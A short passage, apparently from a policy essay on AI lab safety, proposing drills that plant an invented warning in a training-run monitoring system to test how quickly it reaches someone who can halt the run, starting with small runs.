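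The assessors could also run a drill in which they put an invented warning into the monitoring system and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the training run, and whether that person stops it. This would test the kind of communication that failed at OpenAI in July, without waiting for an accident. Pausing a large training run wastes expensive computing, so the first drills should use small runs.
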